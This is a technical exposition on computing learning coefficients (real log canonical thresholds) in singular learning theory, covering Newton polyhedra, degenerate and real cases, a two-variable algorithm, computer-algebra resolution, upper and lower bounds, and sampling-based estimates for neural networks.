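$$w_j=u_1^{v_{1j}}u_2^{v_{2j}}\cdots u_d^{v_{dj}},$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are vectors of non-negative integers with determinant $\pm1$. Write $|v_i|$ for the sum of the entries of $v_i$. Up to sign, the Jacobian is the product of the powers $u_i^{|v_i|-1}$, and a monomial $w^\alpha$ becomes the product of the powers $u_i^{v_i\cdot\alpha}$.

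The faces of the polyhedron determine the charts. For each vertex, the non-negative vectors $v$ for which $v\cdot\alpha$ is smallest at that vertex form a cone, and together these cones fill the non-negative orthant. We cut each cone into pieces, each spanned by $d$ integer vectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ with determinant $\pm1$, and use one chart per piece. In each chart, the vertex's monomial divides all the other monomials of $K$, so $K$ equals a product of powers $u_i^{N(v_i)}$ times a remaining factor, where $N(v)$ is the minimum of $v\cdot\alpha$ over the polyhedron. On the part of the chart that maps to the origin, the remaining factor takes the values of face polynomials, so it never vanishes there if the divergence is non-degenerate.

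The ratio for $u_i$ is therefore $|v_i|/N(v_i)$. The hyperplane $v_i\cdot\alpha=N(v_i)$ touches the polyhedron from below and crosses the diagonal at $t=N(v_i)/|v_i|$, the reciprocal of this ratio. The diagonal enters the polyhedron at $t=\ell$. No hyperplane crosses the diagonal beyond that point, and at least one crosses it there, so the smallest ratio is $1/\ell$. If the entry point lies on a face of codimension $c$, some chart contains $c$ vectors whose hyperplanes all pass through it, which gives $m=c$. Lin follows this argument in a form that also allows monomial factors in the prior.

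For the cusp $y^2-x^3$, the exponents $(0,2)$ and $(3,0)$ lie on the line $2\alpha_1+3\alpha_2=6$. The diagonal meets this line at $t=\frac65$, so the rule gives $\frac56$. Besides the two axis directions, the fan of cones needs the vectors $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. Their ratios are $\frac22$, $\frac33$ and $\frac56$, which match the rows for $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ in the resolution by three blow-ups.

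### When terms cancel

The rule gives the wrong coefficient for $K=(x+y)^2$, which is degenerate because its face polynomial, $(x+y)^2$ itself, vanishes on the line $y=-x$. The exponents are $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, so the diagonal enters the polyhedron at $(1,1)$ and the rule gives $\lambda=1$. Taking $s=x+y$ as a coordinate gives $K=s^2$, so the correct value is $\lambda=\frac12$.

The missing ratio appears when we blow up the origin. With $x=u$ and $y=uv$ we get $K=u^2(1+v)^2$ with Jacobian $u$. The ratio for $u$ is 1, which is the one the polygon gives. The ratio $\frac12$ belongs to the factor $1+v$, which vanishes away from the axes of the chart, and no vector $v_i$ corresponds to it. The blow-up already puts $K$ in normal crossing form, so Lin's rule, which is stated for every function that the toric map resolves, is slightly too broad.

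Changing coordinates before drawing the polygon fixes this. In the coordinates $(s,y)$, the polygon of $s^2$ has its corner at $(2,0)$, the diagonal enters it at $(2,2)$, and the rule gives $\frac12$. Coordinates in which the rule gives the true value are called adapted. Lin's example $(x+y)^2+y^4$ also needs adapted coordinates. In the original coordinates, the rule gives 1. Dropping the term $y^4$, which lies on no bounded face, would leave $(x+y)^2$, whose coefficient is $\frac12$. In the coordinates $(s,y)$, the function is $s^2+y^4$, the distance is $\frac43$, and $\lambda=\frac34$.

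When the rule is wrong, its value $1/\ell$ is too large, because near the origin $K$ is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of finitely many of its monomials, and that sum has coefficient $1/\ell$. So the rule gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ in any analytic coordinates.

This also proves the bound $\lambda\le(d+r)/4$ for a Hessian of rank $r$. Choose linear coordinates so that only $w_1,\dots,w_r$ occur in the linear terms of the generators. Every exponent then satisfies

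$$\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_r+\tfrac12(\alpha_{r+1}+\dots+\alpha_d)\ge1,$$

so the distance for the ideal is at least $2/(d+r)$.

### Real zeros on the faces

The rule needs one more correction for functions that change sign. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, November 2026) proves the corrected rule for non-degenerate real functions $f$. If no polynomial of a bounded face has a real zero off the coordinate hyperplanes, the threshold of $f$ is $1/\ell$. If at least one does, the threshold is the smaller of 1 and $1/\ell$. In the second case, part of the hypersurface $f=0$ remains in the resolved space alongside the exceptional divisors, and that part has ratio 1.

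The functions $x^2+y^2+z^2$ and $x^2+y^2-z^2$ have the same polyhedron, with $\ell=\frac23$. The first has no real zeros off the coordinate planes and has threshold $\frac32$, while the second vanishes on a cone and has threshold 1. A non-degenerate divergence always belongs to the first case, so the cap at 1 never applies to it.

Jaudon also treats the regions $f\ge0$ and $f\le0$ separately. The polygon of $x^9+y^4+x^4y^2$ has two bounded edges, and the diagonal crosses the one with polynomial $y^4+x^4y^2$, which gives $\frac38$. Because that polynomial is never negative, only the other edge counts on the region $f\le0$, and extending it to the diagonal gives $\frac7{18}$. A model with $K=f^2$ and the constraint $f\le0$ on its parameters would therefore have $\lambda=\frac7{36}$ at this point instead of $\frac3{16}$.

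Jaudon reads $\ell$ from the bounded facets, which is safe if $f$ contains a pure power of every variable. Kullback-Leibler divergences often lack a pure power of some variable. For example, the polygon of $a^2b^2$ has no bounded edge, so one has to read $\ell$ from its whole boundary.

### Why layered models are degenerate

Aoyagi stresses that most functions from layered models are degenerate with respect to their Newton polyhedra, and that their singularities are not isolated. This happens because hidden units can cancel one another. For two tanh units and a true function of zero, the ideal is $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2,\ a_1b_1^3+a_2b_2^3)$. Its polyhedron is that of the monomials $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$, for which the rule gives $\lambda=1$ and $m=3$. The true values are $\lambda=\frac23$ and $m=1$. The rule fails because the polyhedron does not reflect the cancellation of the two products along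 $a_1b_1=-a_2b_2$, where the second generator controls the volume.

With $H$ units the rule gives $H/2$. At $H=100$ this is ten times the true value.

A polyhedron can still shorten the calculation once a change of coordinates has removed the cancellation. For two units, the first blow-up and the coordinate $c=a_1+a_2t$ produced the ideal $(sc,\ s^3a_2t(t^2-1))$ with Jacobian $s$. Near $t=0$ the factor $t^2-1$ does not vanish, so the ideal is monomial, with exponents $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(3,0,1,1)$ in the variables $(s,c,a_2,t)$. Lin's version of the rule accounts for a Jacobian $w^h$ by replacing the diagonal with the ray through $(h_1+1,\dots,h_d+1)$, here $(2,1,1,1)$. Let $\theta$ be the share of the first exponent vector in a weighted average of the two. The point $\rho\,(2,1,1,1)$ lies in the polyhedron if, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

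$$3-2\theta\le2\rho,\qquad\theta\le\rho,\qquad1-\theta\le\rho .$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is $\frac34$, at $\theta=\frac34$. So $\lambda=1/(2\cdot\frac34)=\frac23$, and the three remaining rounds of blow-ups are unnecessary. The points $t=\pm1$ give the same answer.

Lin applied similar coordinate changes to real data, a $3\times3$ table of recovery times and family visits for 132 patients with schizophrenia. The model has two hidden states and nine parameters. At the best-fitting distribution, the coordinate changes turn the ideal into one generated by seven coordinates, so $\lambda=\frac72$, whereas BIC uses $\frac92$. The exact log marginal likelihood is $-273.2$, compared with $-275.9$ from the formula with $\lambda=\frac72$ and $-280.8$ from BIC.

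### Two parameters: from Varchenko to an exact algorithm

Adapted coordinates always exist in two variables. Varchenko proved this in 1976 for isolated singularities, and Duong Phong, Elias Stein and Jacob Sturm extended it to all analytic functions in 1999. Collins's *Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2* (2017) gives a modern treatment.

The criterion for adapted coordinates is weaker than non-degeneracy. The polynomial of a bounded edge is a monomial times factors of the form $(y^q-cx^p)^\mu$, where $p$ and $q$ have no common divisor and $c$ may be complex. The rule gives the true threshold if every multiplicity $\mu$ is at most $\ell$. Only the edge that the diagonal crosses can have a larger multiplicity. Each factor on its own has distance $\mu pq/(p+q)$, which cannot exceed $\ell$, so $\mu$ is less than $\ell$ whenever $p$ and $q$ are both at least 2. For example,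 the squared cusp $(y^2-x^3)^2$ is degenerate, but $\mu=2$ is less than $\ell=\frac{12}5$, so the rule correctly gives $\frac5{12}$.

A violation therefore requires $p=1$ or $q=1$. If $q=1$, the factor is $(y-cx^p)^\mu$, and replacing $y$ by $y+cx^p$ turns it into $y^\mu$. One then draws the new polygon and repeats the test. If $p=1$, the same argument applies with $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

This procedure may never stop. Take

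$$f=(y-x-xy)^2,$$

which vanishes twice on the curve $y=x/(1-x)=x+x^2+x^3+\cdots$. The first substitution removes $x$, the second $x^2$, and so on. The successive values of $1/\ell$ are $1,\frac34,\frac23,\frac58,\dots$, which approach the true value $\frac12$ without reaching it. Paemurru (2024), in *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity*, proves the corresponding theorem for complex power series, including non-isolated singularities, and proposes a procedure that has this problem too.

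In August 2026, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found a stopping rule that gives the first deterministic algorithm for computing the exact threshold of any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients. Let $d_x$ and $d_y$ be the polynomial's degrees in $x$ and $y$.

1. Draw the Newton polygon and compute $\ell$.
2. If the diagonal enters at a vertex or on an unbounded edge, or if $p,q\ge2$ on the edge it crosses, return $1/\ell$.
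3. Otherwise find the multiplicities of the factors on that edge. If none exceeds $\ell$, return $1/\ell$.
4. If a factor $(y-cx^p)^\mu$ has $\mu>\ell$, replace $y$ by $y+cx^p$ and go back to the first step.
5. If the test still fails once the exponent $p$ has reached $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$, return $1/\mu$.

The last step works because two different solutions $y(x)$ of $f=0$ cannot agree beyond order $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues derive this limit from the discriminant, a polynomial in $x$ that measures how close the solutions are to one another. After that many terms, the substitution has separated the repeated solution from the others, so $\mu$ is its true multiplicity. In the example, both degrees are 2, so the limit is 5. The algorithm therefore makes five substitutions and returns $\frac12$.

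The algorithm also uses only rational numbers. A multiplicity above $\ell$ is more than half the degree of the edge polynomial, so only one root can have such a multiplicity. That root must be rational, because an irrational root would have algebraic conjugates with the same multiplicity. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm takes at most $d_x^2d_y^4$ arithmetic operations.

This gives the threshold at the origin. To find the global coefficient, one has to move each singular point of the zero set to the origin in turn. There are finitely many such points, but their coordinates can be irrational, which the algorithm does not yet cover. At every other zero, $f$ is locally the $k$-th power of a coordinate and the threshold is $1/k$.

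### Networks with repeated weights

The experiments in the same paper use networks that apply one $2\times2$ weight matrix $W$ $L$ times and raise each hidden unit to the power $r$ between layers. The matrix depends on two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Its diagonal entries are $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_2^2$, and both off-diagonal entries are $\theta_1^2$. The true function is zero. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues replaced $K$ by the sum of squared coefficients and computed its threshold at the origin. They compared the results with estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples parameters by taking noisy gradient steps. The table shows the results for $r=2$.

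| Depth $L$ | Exact $\lambda$ | Sampling estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The sampler used one fixed choice of settings, and such estimates are sensitive to that choice. Its estimates were also too low for $r=3$ and $r=4$ wherever it produced one. The exact calculation took between 0.05 and 220 seconds for the cases in the table. Expanding the polynomial becomes the bottleneck at greater depth, and three of the fifteen combinations of $L$ and $r$ did not finish within an hour.

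All twelve exact values fit the formula

$$\lambda=\frac{3(r-1)}{4(r^L-1)}.$$

The paper reports this as an observed pattern, but a scaling argument proves it for every depth. Multiplying $W$ by a constant $c$ multiplies the output by $c^M$, where $M=1+r+\dots+r^{L-1}=(r^L-1)/(r-1)$. So $K$ equals $\|W\|^{2M}$ times its value at the normalised matrix $W/\|W\|$. Three entries of $W$ are squares, so they cannot be negative, and no nonzero symmetric matrix with that property makes the network compute the zero function. The value of $K$ at $W/\|W\|$ therefore stays between two positive constants, and $K$ is comparable to the $M$-th power of $\|W\|^2$. At depth 1, $\|W\|^2$ is comparable to $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2+\theta_2^4$, which is Lin's degenerate example with $\lambda=\frac34$. Raising a function to the power $M$ divides its coefficient by $M$, so $\lambda=\frac{3}{4M}$ at depth $L$.

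The coefficient falls with depth here because every layer reuses the same two parameters, so near the origin the output shrinks like a higher power of them as layers are added. The algorithm handles only two-parameter models, such as those in this family. Varchenko's changes of variable do not extend readily to three or more parameters, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the real threshold in higher dimensions that avoids resolution of singularities.

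## Computer algebra and bounds when a full resolution is out of reach

The exact two-variable algorithm does not apply when there are three or more parameters. For small ideals, a computer algebra system, which calculates with polynomials symbolically, can do the blow-ups instead. For larger ideals, an unfinished resolution still gives bounds on $\lambda$, and simulation can test them.

### What the packages take in and give back

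Singular, a free computer algebra system, has one library that resolves singularities and another that extracts numbers from the result. The first, *resolve_lib* by Fruehbis-Krueger and Pfister, implements Villamayor's constructive version of Hironaka's theorem. It takes a list of polynomials, here the generators of the simplified ideal, and returns a list of charts.

To get $\lambda$ from the charts, we need two numbers for each divisor. Singular's *computeN* returns the power of $f$ along each divisor. Singular's *discrepancy* (2025) returns a number that is easy to mistake for the power of the Jacobian. For $f=x^2+y^2+z^3$ it prints 0, 1, 1. These discrepancies belong to the surface $f=0$, and each equals the power of the Jacobian minus the power of $f$. Doing the three blow-ups by hand gives the powers of $f$, and the rest follows:

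| Divisor | Power of $f$ | Discrepancy | Power of the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5/3 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4/3 |

The surface has ratio 1, which is the minimum, so $K=f^2$ has $\lambda=\frac12$. Using 0, 1, 1 as the powers of the Jacobian would give $\frac13$ for the third divisor and the wrong value $\lambda=\frac16$. One also has to discard divisors without real points before taking the minimum.

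*Desingularization in Computational Applications and Experiments* (2013) includes Singular code for several applications of desingularization. Blanco (2011), in *Desingularization Algorithms*, compares the implementations in Singular and treats binomial and toric ideals separately because their structure is much simpler. The methods for these ideals are worth trying first when the generators are monomials or differences of two monomials.

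### A family that stalls at ten variables

In their August 2026 paper, Fadinger-Held and Windisch chose the centre of the blow-up themselves and used Macaulay2, another free system, to check the result. Their example compares two ways of averaging fuel economy over $n$ fill-ups, with distances $x_i$ and petrol amounts $y_i$. The correct average is $\sum x_i/\sum y_i$, and the tempting but wrong one is the mean of the ratios $x_i/y_i$. Clearing denominators in the difference between them gives a polynomial $p_n$ in $2n$ variables, with degree $n+1$ and $n^2$ terms.

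For positive $x_i$ and $y_i$, the singular points of $p_n=0$ form the diagonal, where all the $x_i$ are equal and all the $y_i$ are equal. Blowing up the diagonal turns $p_n$ into $x_2^2f$ in one chart. Calculations by hand for $n=2$ and in Macaulay2 for $n=3$ and $n=4$ showed that the surface $f=0$ is smooth and crosses the exceptional divisor transversally. At $n=5$ the calculation was too much for a laptop with 16 GB of memory, although $p_5$ has only 25 terms. Finding only the singular points was feasible up to $n=9$.

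Fadinger-Held and Windisch give the threshold of $p_n$ on the diagonal as 1, with multiplicity 2, for $n=2,3,4$, and conjecture the same for every $n$. The threshold is correct, but the multiplicity is 2 only for $n=2$. The diagonal has codimension $2n-2$, so the Jacobian is $x_2^{2n-3}$, but their proof for $n=3$ and $n=4$ uses $x_2$. With the correct Jacobian, the exceptional divisor has ratio $n-1$, which is larger than 1 for $n\ge3$, so only $f=0$ attains the minimum in those cases.

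In fact, calculus settles the whole family. Let $F$ be the correct average minus the wrong one, which equals $p_n$ up to a nonvanishing factor. Setting $\partial F/\partial x_i=0$ gives $y_i=\frac1n\sum_j y_j$, so all the $y_i$ are equal, and $\partial F/\partial y_i=0$ then makes all the $x_i$ equal. At a diagonal point, the second derivatives across the diagonal form a nondegenerate quadratic form with $n-1$ positive and $n-1$ negative squares. In suitable coordinates, $F$ is therefore

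$$u_1v_1+\dots+u_{n-1}v_{n-1}.$$

This has threshold 1 for every $n$, with multiplicity 2 for $n=2$ and 1 for $n\ge3$. For $K=p_n^2$ the coefficient is $\lambda=\frac12$.

### How long Hironaka's procedure can take

In *Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity*, Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues (2012) proved an upper bound on the running time of resolution, using a hierarchy of growth rates called the Grzegorczyk classes. Each class allows a function from the class below to be repeated, with the number of repetitions as an input. The second class contains the polynomials, the third contains exponentials and towers of exponentials of any fixed height, and the fourth contains towers whose height is the input.

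For an ideal in $d$ parameters, the bound lies in class $d+3$. With three parameters, it is in the sixth class, two classes above towers of variable height. The bound covers the worst case and does not predict the time for a typical ideal. Curves, for example, have polynomial-time algorithms. *Effective resolution of singularities* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the number of parameters matters much more than the degree.

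The induction on the number of variables explains this, because each reduction must combine the conditions that the coefficients $a_i$ have order at least $i$. For a function of order $\mu$, the algorithm can replace $a_i$ by $a_i^{\mu!/i}$, so that every condition becomes "order at least $\mu!$". For $\mu=5$, the new order is at least 120. If it is exactly 120, the next reduction uses $120!$, a number with 199 digits. Each further variable can add another such reduction, and the algorithm must then carry the resulting blow-ups back to the original problem.

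### What an unfinished calculation proves

If a divisor has real points over the part of $W$ where the prior is positive, its ratio is an upper bound on $\lambda$. Any such divisor that a program finds before running out of memory therefore still gives a bound.

The dimension of $W_0$ also gives an upper bound on $\lambda$, without any blow-up. Suppose $W_0$ is smooth near some interior point and has codimension $c$ there. Since $K$ is zero on $W_0$ and never negative, its first derivatives vanish on $W_0$, so near this point $K$ is at most a constant times the squared distance to $W_0$. Nearby parameters within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $W_0$ then have $K<\varepsilon$. They fill a volume of order $\varepsilon^{c/2}$, so $\lambda\le c/2$.

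Lower bounds are harder because they have to account for every nearly optimal parameter. Without a complete resolution, we need a simpler function $H$ whose coefficient we know and which satisfies $H\le CK$ for some constant $C$. The easiest way to find one is to drop generators from the sum of squares. For two tanh units with target zero, dropping the second generator leaves $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)^2$, which has coefficient $\frac12$. The ratio from the second blow-up gives the upper bound, so $\frac12\le\lambda\le\frac34$.

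Comparison can also finish an incomplete resolution. The third blow-up of the same network left one chart with ideal $s^3\cdot(c'',R)$ and Jacobian $s^3$, where $R=a_2t(t^2-1)$. The factor $s^6$ in $K$ has coefficient $\frac46$. The remaining factor $c''^2+R^2$ does not involve $s$, and the sum rule gives it $\frac12+\frac12=1$. By the product rule, this chart has $\lambda=\frac23$, so the last two blow-ups were unnecessary.

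### A bound for three-layer networks

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, from March 2026, derives a general formula from a partial resolution. The network has $N$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $M$ outputs, and the true function is a network with $H^*<H$ hidden units. The activation function $\sigma$ is analytic but not a polynomial, with $\sigma(0)=0$. At the parameter considered here, $H^*$ units reproduce the true function and the other $S=H-H^*$ units have all weights zero.

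Each degree $m$ that occurs in the Taylor series of $\sigma$ contributes

$$n_m=M\binom{m+N-1}{m}$$

equations, one for each output and each monomial of degree $m$ in the inputs. These equations have degree $m$ in the incoming weights of the surplus units. Under a mild independence condition on the inputs and the true weights, the bound is

$$2\lambda\le(M+N)H^*+\max\Big\{\sum_m t_m:\ 0\le t_m\le n_m,\ \sum_m t_m\le MS,\ \sum_m m\,t_m\le NS\Big\}.$$

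The paper explains the maximum as a shopping problem. There are $n_m$ equations of degree $m$ for sale, each at price $m$. The buyer has a budget of $NS$, the number of incoming weights of the surplus units, and wants at most $MS$ equations, the number of outgoing weights. The buyer may buy fractions of an equation, and the best strategy is to buy the cheapest equations first.

The volume argument for tanh networks explains why a budget appears. Let $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$ and suppose the surplus incoming weights all have size $\delta^\tau$. These weights occupy a volume of order $\delta^{\tau NS}$, and each equation with $m\tau<1$ reduces the volume available to the outgoing weights by a factor of $\delta^{1-m\tau}$. By linear programming duality, the minimum over $\tau$ of the total exponent of $\delta$ equals the maximum attainable within the budget.

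The proof first blows up the set where the surplus incoming weights and the deviations from the true units vanish. It then uses the equations as coordinates in place of the outgoing weights and continues blowing up until the ideal is monomial. The change of coordinates requires a Jacobian matrix to have full rank. This condition fails, for example, where two tanh units have equal incoming weights. The proof leaves out the neighbourhoods of such points, so it gives only an upper bound. If the rank condition held at every nonzero choice of incoming weights, the bound would be exact.

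Take four tanh units with one input and one output, and let the truth be a single unit. The true unit contributes 2. The three surplus units provide a budget of 3, and the prices are $1,3,5,\dots$ The budget buys the first equation and two thirds of the second, so

$$2\lambda\le2+1+\tfrac23,\qquad\lambda\le\tfrac{11}6 .$$

Near this parameter, $W_0$ has codimension 5 at its smooth points, so its dimension gives only the bound $\frac52$. This bound is loose because it is based on $K$ being quadratic in all five directions. Where the surplus incoming weights are zero and the outgoing ones are not, $K$ is quadratic in only three of these directions and grows like a sixth power in the other two, which directly gives $\frac32+\frac26=\frac{11}6$.

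The global coefficient is even smaller. If the surplus units instead copy the true unit's incoming weight, the values become $2,3,4,\dots$ and the bound falls to $\frac53$. For tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two bounds agrees with the exact coefficient that Aoyagi had already found.

The dimension of $W_0$ sometimes gives the better bound. If $\sigma(x)=x$, the true function is zero and $N=M=H=d$, the version of the theorem for polynomial activations gives $\lambda\le d^2/2$, while the exact value for even $d$ is $3d^2/8$. The optimal parameters are the pairs of $d\times d$ matrices with $AB=0$. Those in which both matrices have rank $d/2$ form a smooth set of codimension $3d^2/4$, so the dimension bound, which is half the codimension, equals the exact value.

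### Checking a value by simulation

With few parameters, we can measure the volume directly. Draw parameters from the prior, record the fraction with $K<\varepsilon$ for a range of $\varepsilon$, and fit

$$\log V=\text{constant}+\lambda\log\varepsilon+(m-1)\log\log\tfrac1\varepsilon .$$

The measured slope converges slowly, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small, and the number of draws required then limits the method. A 5% error in $V$ requires about 400 draws below the threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and a constant factor of 1 in the volume, this takes about four million draws in total for the network with two tanh units, where $\lambda=\frac23$, and about four trillion for the four-unit network, where $\lambda=\frac53$.

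Larger models require a sampler that concentrates on good parameters. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, test an estimator based on the average loss near an optimum $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The printed formula has $1/\beta$ where it should have $\beta$. The expectation is over parameters weighted by $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$ and a penalty that keeps them close to $w^*$. Let $t=n\beta$. Without noise, the average of $K$ under the weight $e^{-tK}\varphi$ is $-\frac{d}{dt}\log Z(t)$, and multiplying by $t$ gives approximately $\lambda-(m-1)/\log t$. A small $\beta$ suppresses the sampling noise because the random term in the standard form has a factor of $\sqrt\beta$.

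Furman and Lau estimated learning coefficients by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which computes each gradient from a small batch of data. In linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates matched Aoyagi's exact coefficients. Aoyagi's values are global, while the estimates are local to a randomly chosen optimum, so the test assumes that the local and global coefficients are close. In a small ReLU network, the estimates agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step, but this agreement does not show that either sampler gives the true coefficient.

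If the simulated value is clearly below the algebraic one, the algebra may have missed a divisor, but there are also numerical causes. A multiplicity above 1 lowers both the uncorrected slope and the sampling estimate, and so does a sampler that has not moved far enough. Insufficient movement probably explains much of the underestimation that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found in networks with repeated weights. Their chains took 10,000 steps of size $10^{-5}$ from the origin, so the noise alone would move each parameter by about $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.3$. At depth 5 with squared activations, $K$ is comparable to $\|W\|^{62}$, which is about $2\times10^{-10}$ even at $\|W\|=0.7$. The loss would therefore have been almost zero along the chains. This problem gets worse with depth, and their errors also grew with depth.

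A simulated value clearly above the algebraic one suggests a different mistake, such as dropping a power of the Jacobian or counting a divisor without real points. The simulated value can also be too high because overly large steps keep the sampler at too high a loss, or because the sampler started at the wrong optimum and measured a larger local coefficient. The volume slope can be too steep if the parameters that determine $\lambda$ dominate only at much smaller $\varepsilon$.

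Repeating the simulation with smaller $\varepsilon$, longer chains or smaller steps helps separate these causes, because numerical errors should shrink while a mistake in the algebra remains. Restricting the draws to a small ball around one optimal parameter tests the local coefficient there.

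## Why complex answers cannot be copied to real models

Most theorems about thresholds, and most programs that resolve singularities, work over the complex numbers. But model parameters are real, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the literature on real thresholds as sparse compared with the complex one. The threshold you find when you look up a singularity is therefore usually the complex one. It is a lower bound for the real threshold, and for a divergence it is often much too small.

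### One resolution, two minima

Let $f$ be a polynomial with real coefficients. Its complex log canonical threshold at a point is the largest $c$ such that $|f|^{-2s}$ is integrable near that point in $\mathbb{C}^d$ for every $s<c$. The real threshold uses $|f|^{-s}$ on $\mathbb{R}^d$. The complex exponent has an extra factor of 2 because a complex coordinate ranges over a plane. For $f=x$, the complex integral is $\int r^{-2s}\,r\,dr$ in polar coordinates and the real one is $\int|x|^{-s}dx$, and both converge exactly when $s<1$.

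Both thresholds come from a single resolution, as long as its centres and divisors have real equations. Let $N_j$ be the power of $f$ along the divisor $E_j$, and $h_j$ the power of the Jacobian. Complex volumes scale by the square of the Jacobian's absolute value, so near $E_j$ the complex integral behaves like $\int r^{2h_j-2sN_j}\,r\,dr$. It converges exactly when $s<(h_j+1)/N_j$. Real integration gives the same ratio, but only for divisors that have real points. Saito and Jaudon both state the result:

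$$\mathrm{lct}(f)=\min_{j}\frac{h_j+1}{N_j}\;\le\;\min_{j:\,E_j(\mathbb{R})\neq\emptyset}\frac{h_j+1}{N_j}=\mathrm{rlct}(f).$$

A divisor $E_j$ counts if it has even one real point. Since the divisors are smooth, $E_j$ then contains a real patch of dimension $d-1$ around that point.

For $f=x^2+y^2+z^2$, blowing up the origin with $x=u$, $y=uv$, $z=uw$ gives $u^2(1+v^2+w^2)$ with Jacobian $u^2$. The exceptional divisor $u=0$ has ratio $\frac32$. The surface $1+v^2+w^2=0$ has ratio 1 but no real points, so the complex threshold is 1 and the real threshold is $\frac32$. Refining the complex calculation cannot recover the real threshold, because replacing $z$ by $iz$ turns $f$ into $x^2+y^2-z^2$, whose real threshold is 1.

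The multiplicity can differ even when the thresholds agree. Jaudon's example is $x^2+y^2$, for which both thresholds are 1. Over the complex numbers it factors as $(x+iy)(x-iy)$, a product of two coordinates, so the complex pole is double, while the real pole is simple. The divisors therefore need real equations. The two complex lines are already in normal crossing form and meet at a real point, so a program that stopped resolving there would give $m=2$.

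### Why a divergence makes the gap routine

The complex threshold of a single function $f$ never exceeds 1 at a zero. The complex zero set of $f$ is a hypersurface, and near a typical point of it, $f$ is the $k$-th power of a coordinate, with threshold $1/k$. Over the real numbers, the threshold can exceed 1, which Aoyagi calls a significant difference between the two fields.

The real zero set of a divergence $K\ge0$ is often much smaller than its complex zero set, because a sum of real squares is zero only if every square is zero. Saito calls a function $f$ exceptional if its real zero set has codimension 2 or more, and ordinary if the codimension is 1. The exceptional case is the usual one in statistics. In that case, the hypersurface $f=0$ itself contributes no divisor with real points, so all such divisors come from blow-ups. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$, but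 the complex threshold of its quadratic divergence is 1 for every $d\ge2$. In the factor analysis example with ten variables, $\lambda$ was at least 12.5, while the complex threshold is at most 1.

The comparison rule also fails for complex thresholds. The functions $x^4+y^4+z^4$ and $(x^2+y^2+z^2)^2$ are comparable on $\mathbb{R}^3$, so they share the real threshold $\frac34$, but their complex thresholds are $\frac34$ and $\frac12$, respectively. Simplifying $K$ by real inequalities and then looking up the complex threshold can therefore give different answers depending on the simplification.

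Working with the ideal avoids much of this trouble. Lin describes the complex threshold of an ideal $I=(f_1,\dots,f_r)$ using the integral of $(|f_1|^2+\dots+|f_r|^2)^{-s}$, in which complex values cannot cancel. For $(x,y,z)$ the threshold is 3, since $\mathbb{C}^3$ has six real dimensions. Jaudon's inequality also covers ideals. If $K$ is comparable to $\sum f_i^2$, then $2\lambda$ is the real threshold of $I$ in Lin's convention, and therefore

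$$\lambda\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{lct}(I).$$

For a regular model, this bound gives the exact value, $d/2$. It is never worse than the bound obtained by treating $\sum f_i^2$ as a single function, because $|\sum f_i^2|\le\sum|f_i|^2$ on $\mathbb{C}^d$.

A gap between the complex bound and $\lambda$ can remain when the generators contain sums of squares. For example, a linear network with one input, three hidden units and one output has slope $a^2+b^2+c^2$ if each hidden unit has the same incoming and outgoing weight. If the true slope is zero, $K$ is proportional to $(a^2+b^2+c^2)^2$ and $\lambda=\frac34$. The ideal $(a^2+b^2+c^2)$ has complex threshold 1, which gives only $\lambda\ge\frac12$.

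### When the two thresholds agree

The real and complex thresholds agree exactly when some divisor with the smallest ratio has a real point, by the two minimum formulas. For two tanh units with target zero, every divisor in the resolution computed by hand had real points, since the remaining factors vanished at $t=0$ and $t=\pm1$. The complex threshold of that ideal is therefore $\frac43$, and half of it is the correct $\lambda=\frac23$.

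Saito proves a formula for a common type of isolated zero, where the lowest-degree part of $f$ has degree $p$ and no real zeros except the origin. A single blow-up resolves $f$ over the real numbers, and the real threshold is $d/p$. When $p<d$, this exceeds 1, so it must differ from the complex threshold, which is at most 1.

Having a real threshold below 1 does not guarantee agreement. Saito's example in three variables is

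$$f=(x^2+y^2+z^2)^2+h(x,y,z),$$

with $h$ a generic homogeneous polynomial of degree 6. Blowing up the origin gives $u^4(q^2+u^2h)$ with Jacobian $u^2$, where $q=1+v^2+w^2$ and $h$ now stands for $h(1,v,w)$. The ratio is $\frac34$, and over the real numbers the work is finished because $q$ is positive. Over the complex numbers $q$ has zeros, and one has to blow up the curve $u=q=0$ as well. Substituting $q=uq'$ gives $u^6(q'^2+h)$ with Jacobian $u^3$ and ratio $\frac46$. So the real threshold is $\frac34$ and the complex one $\frac23$. The real and complex jumping numbers of this $f$ have only integers in common.

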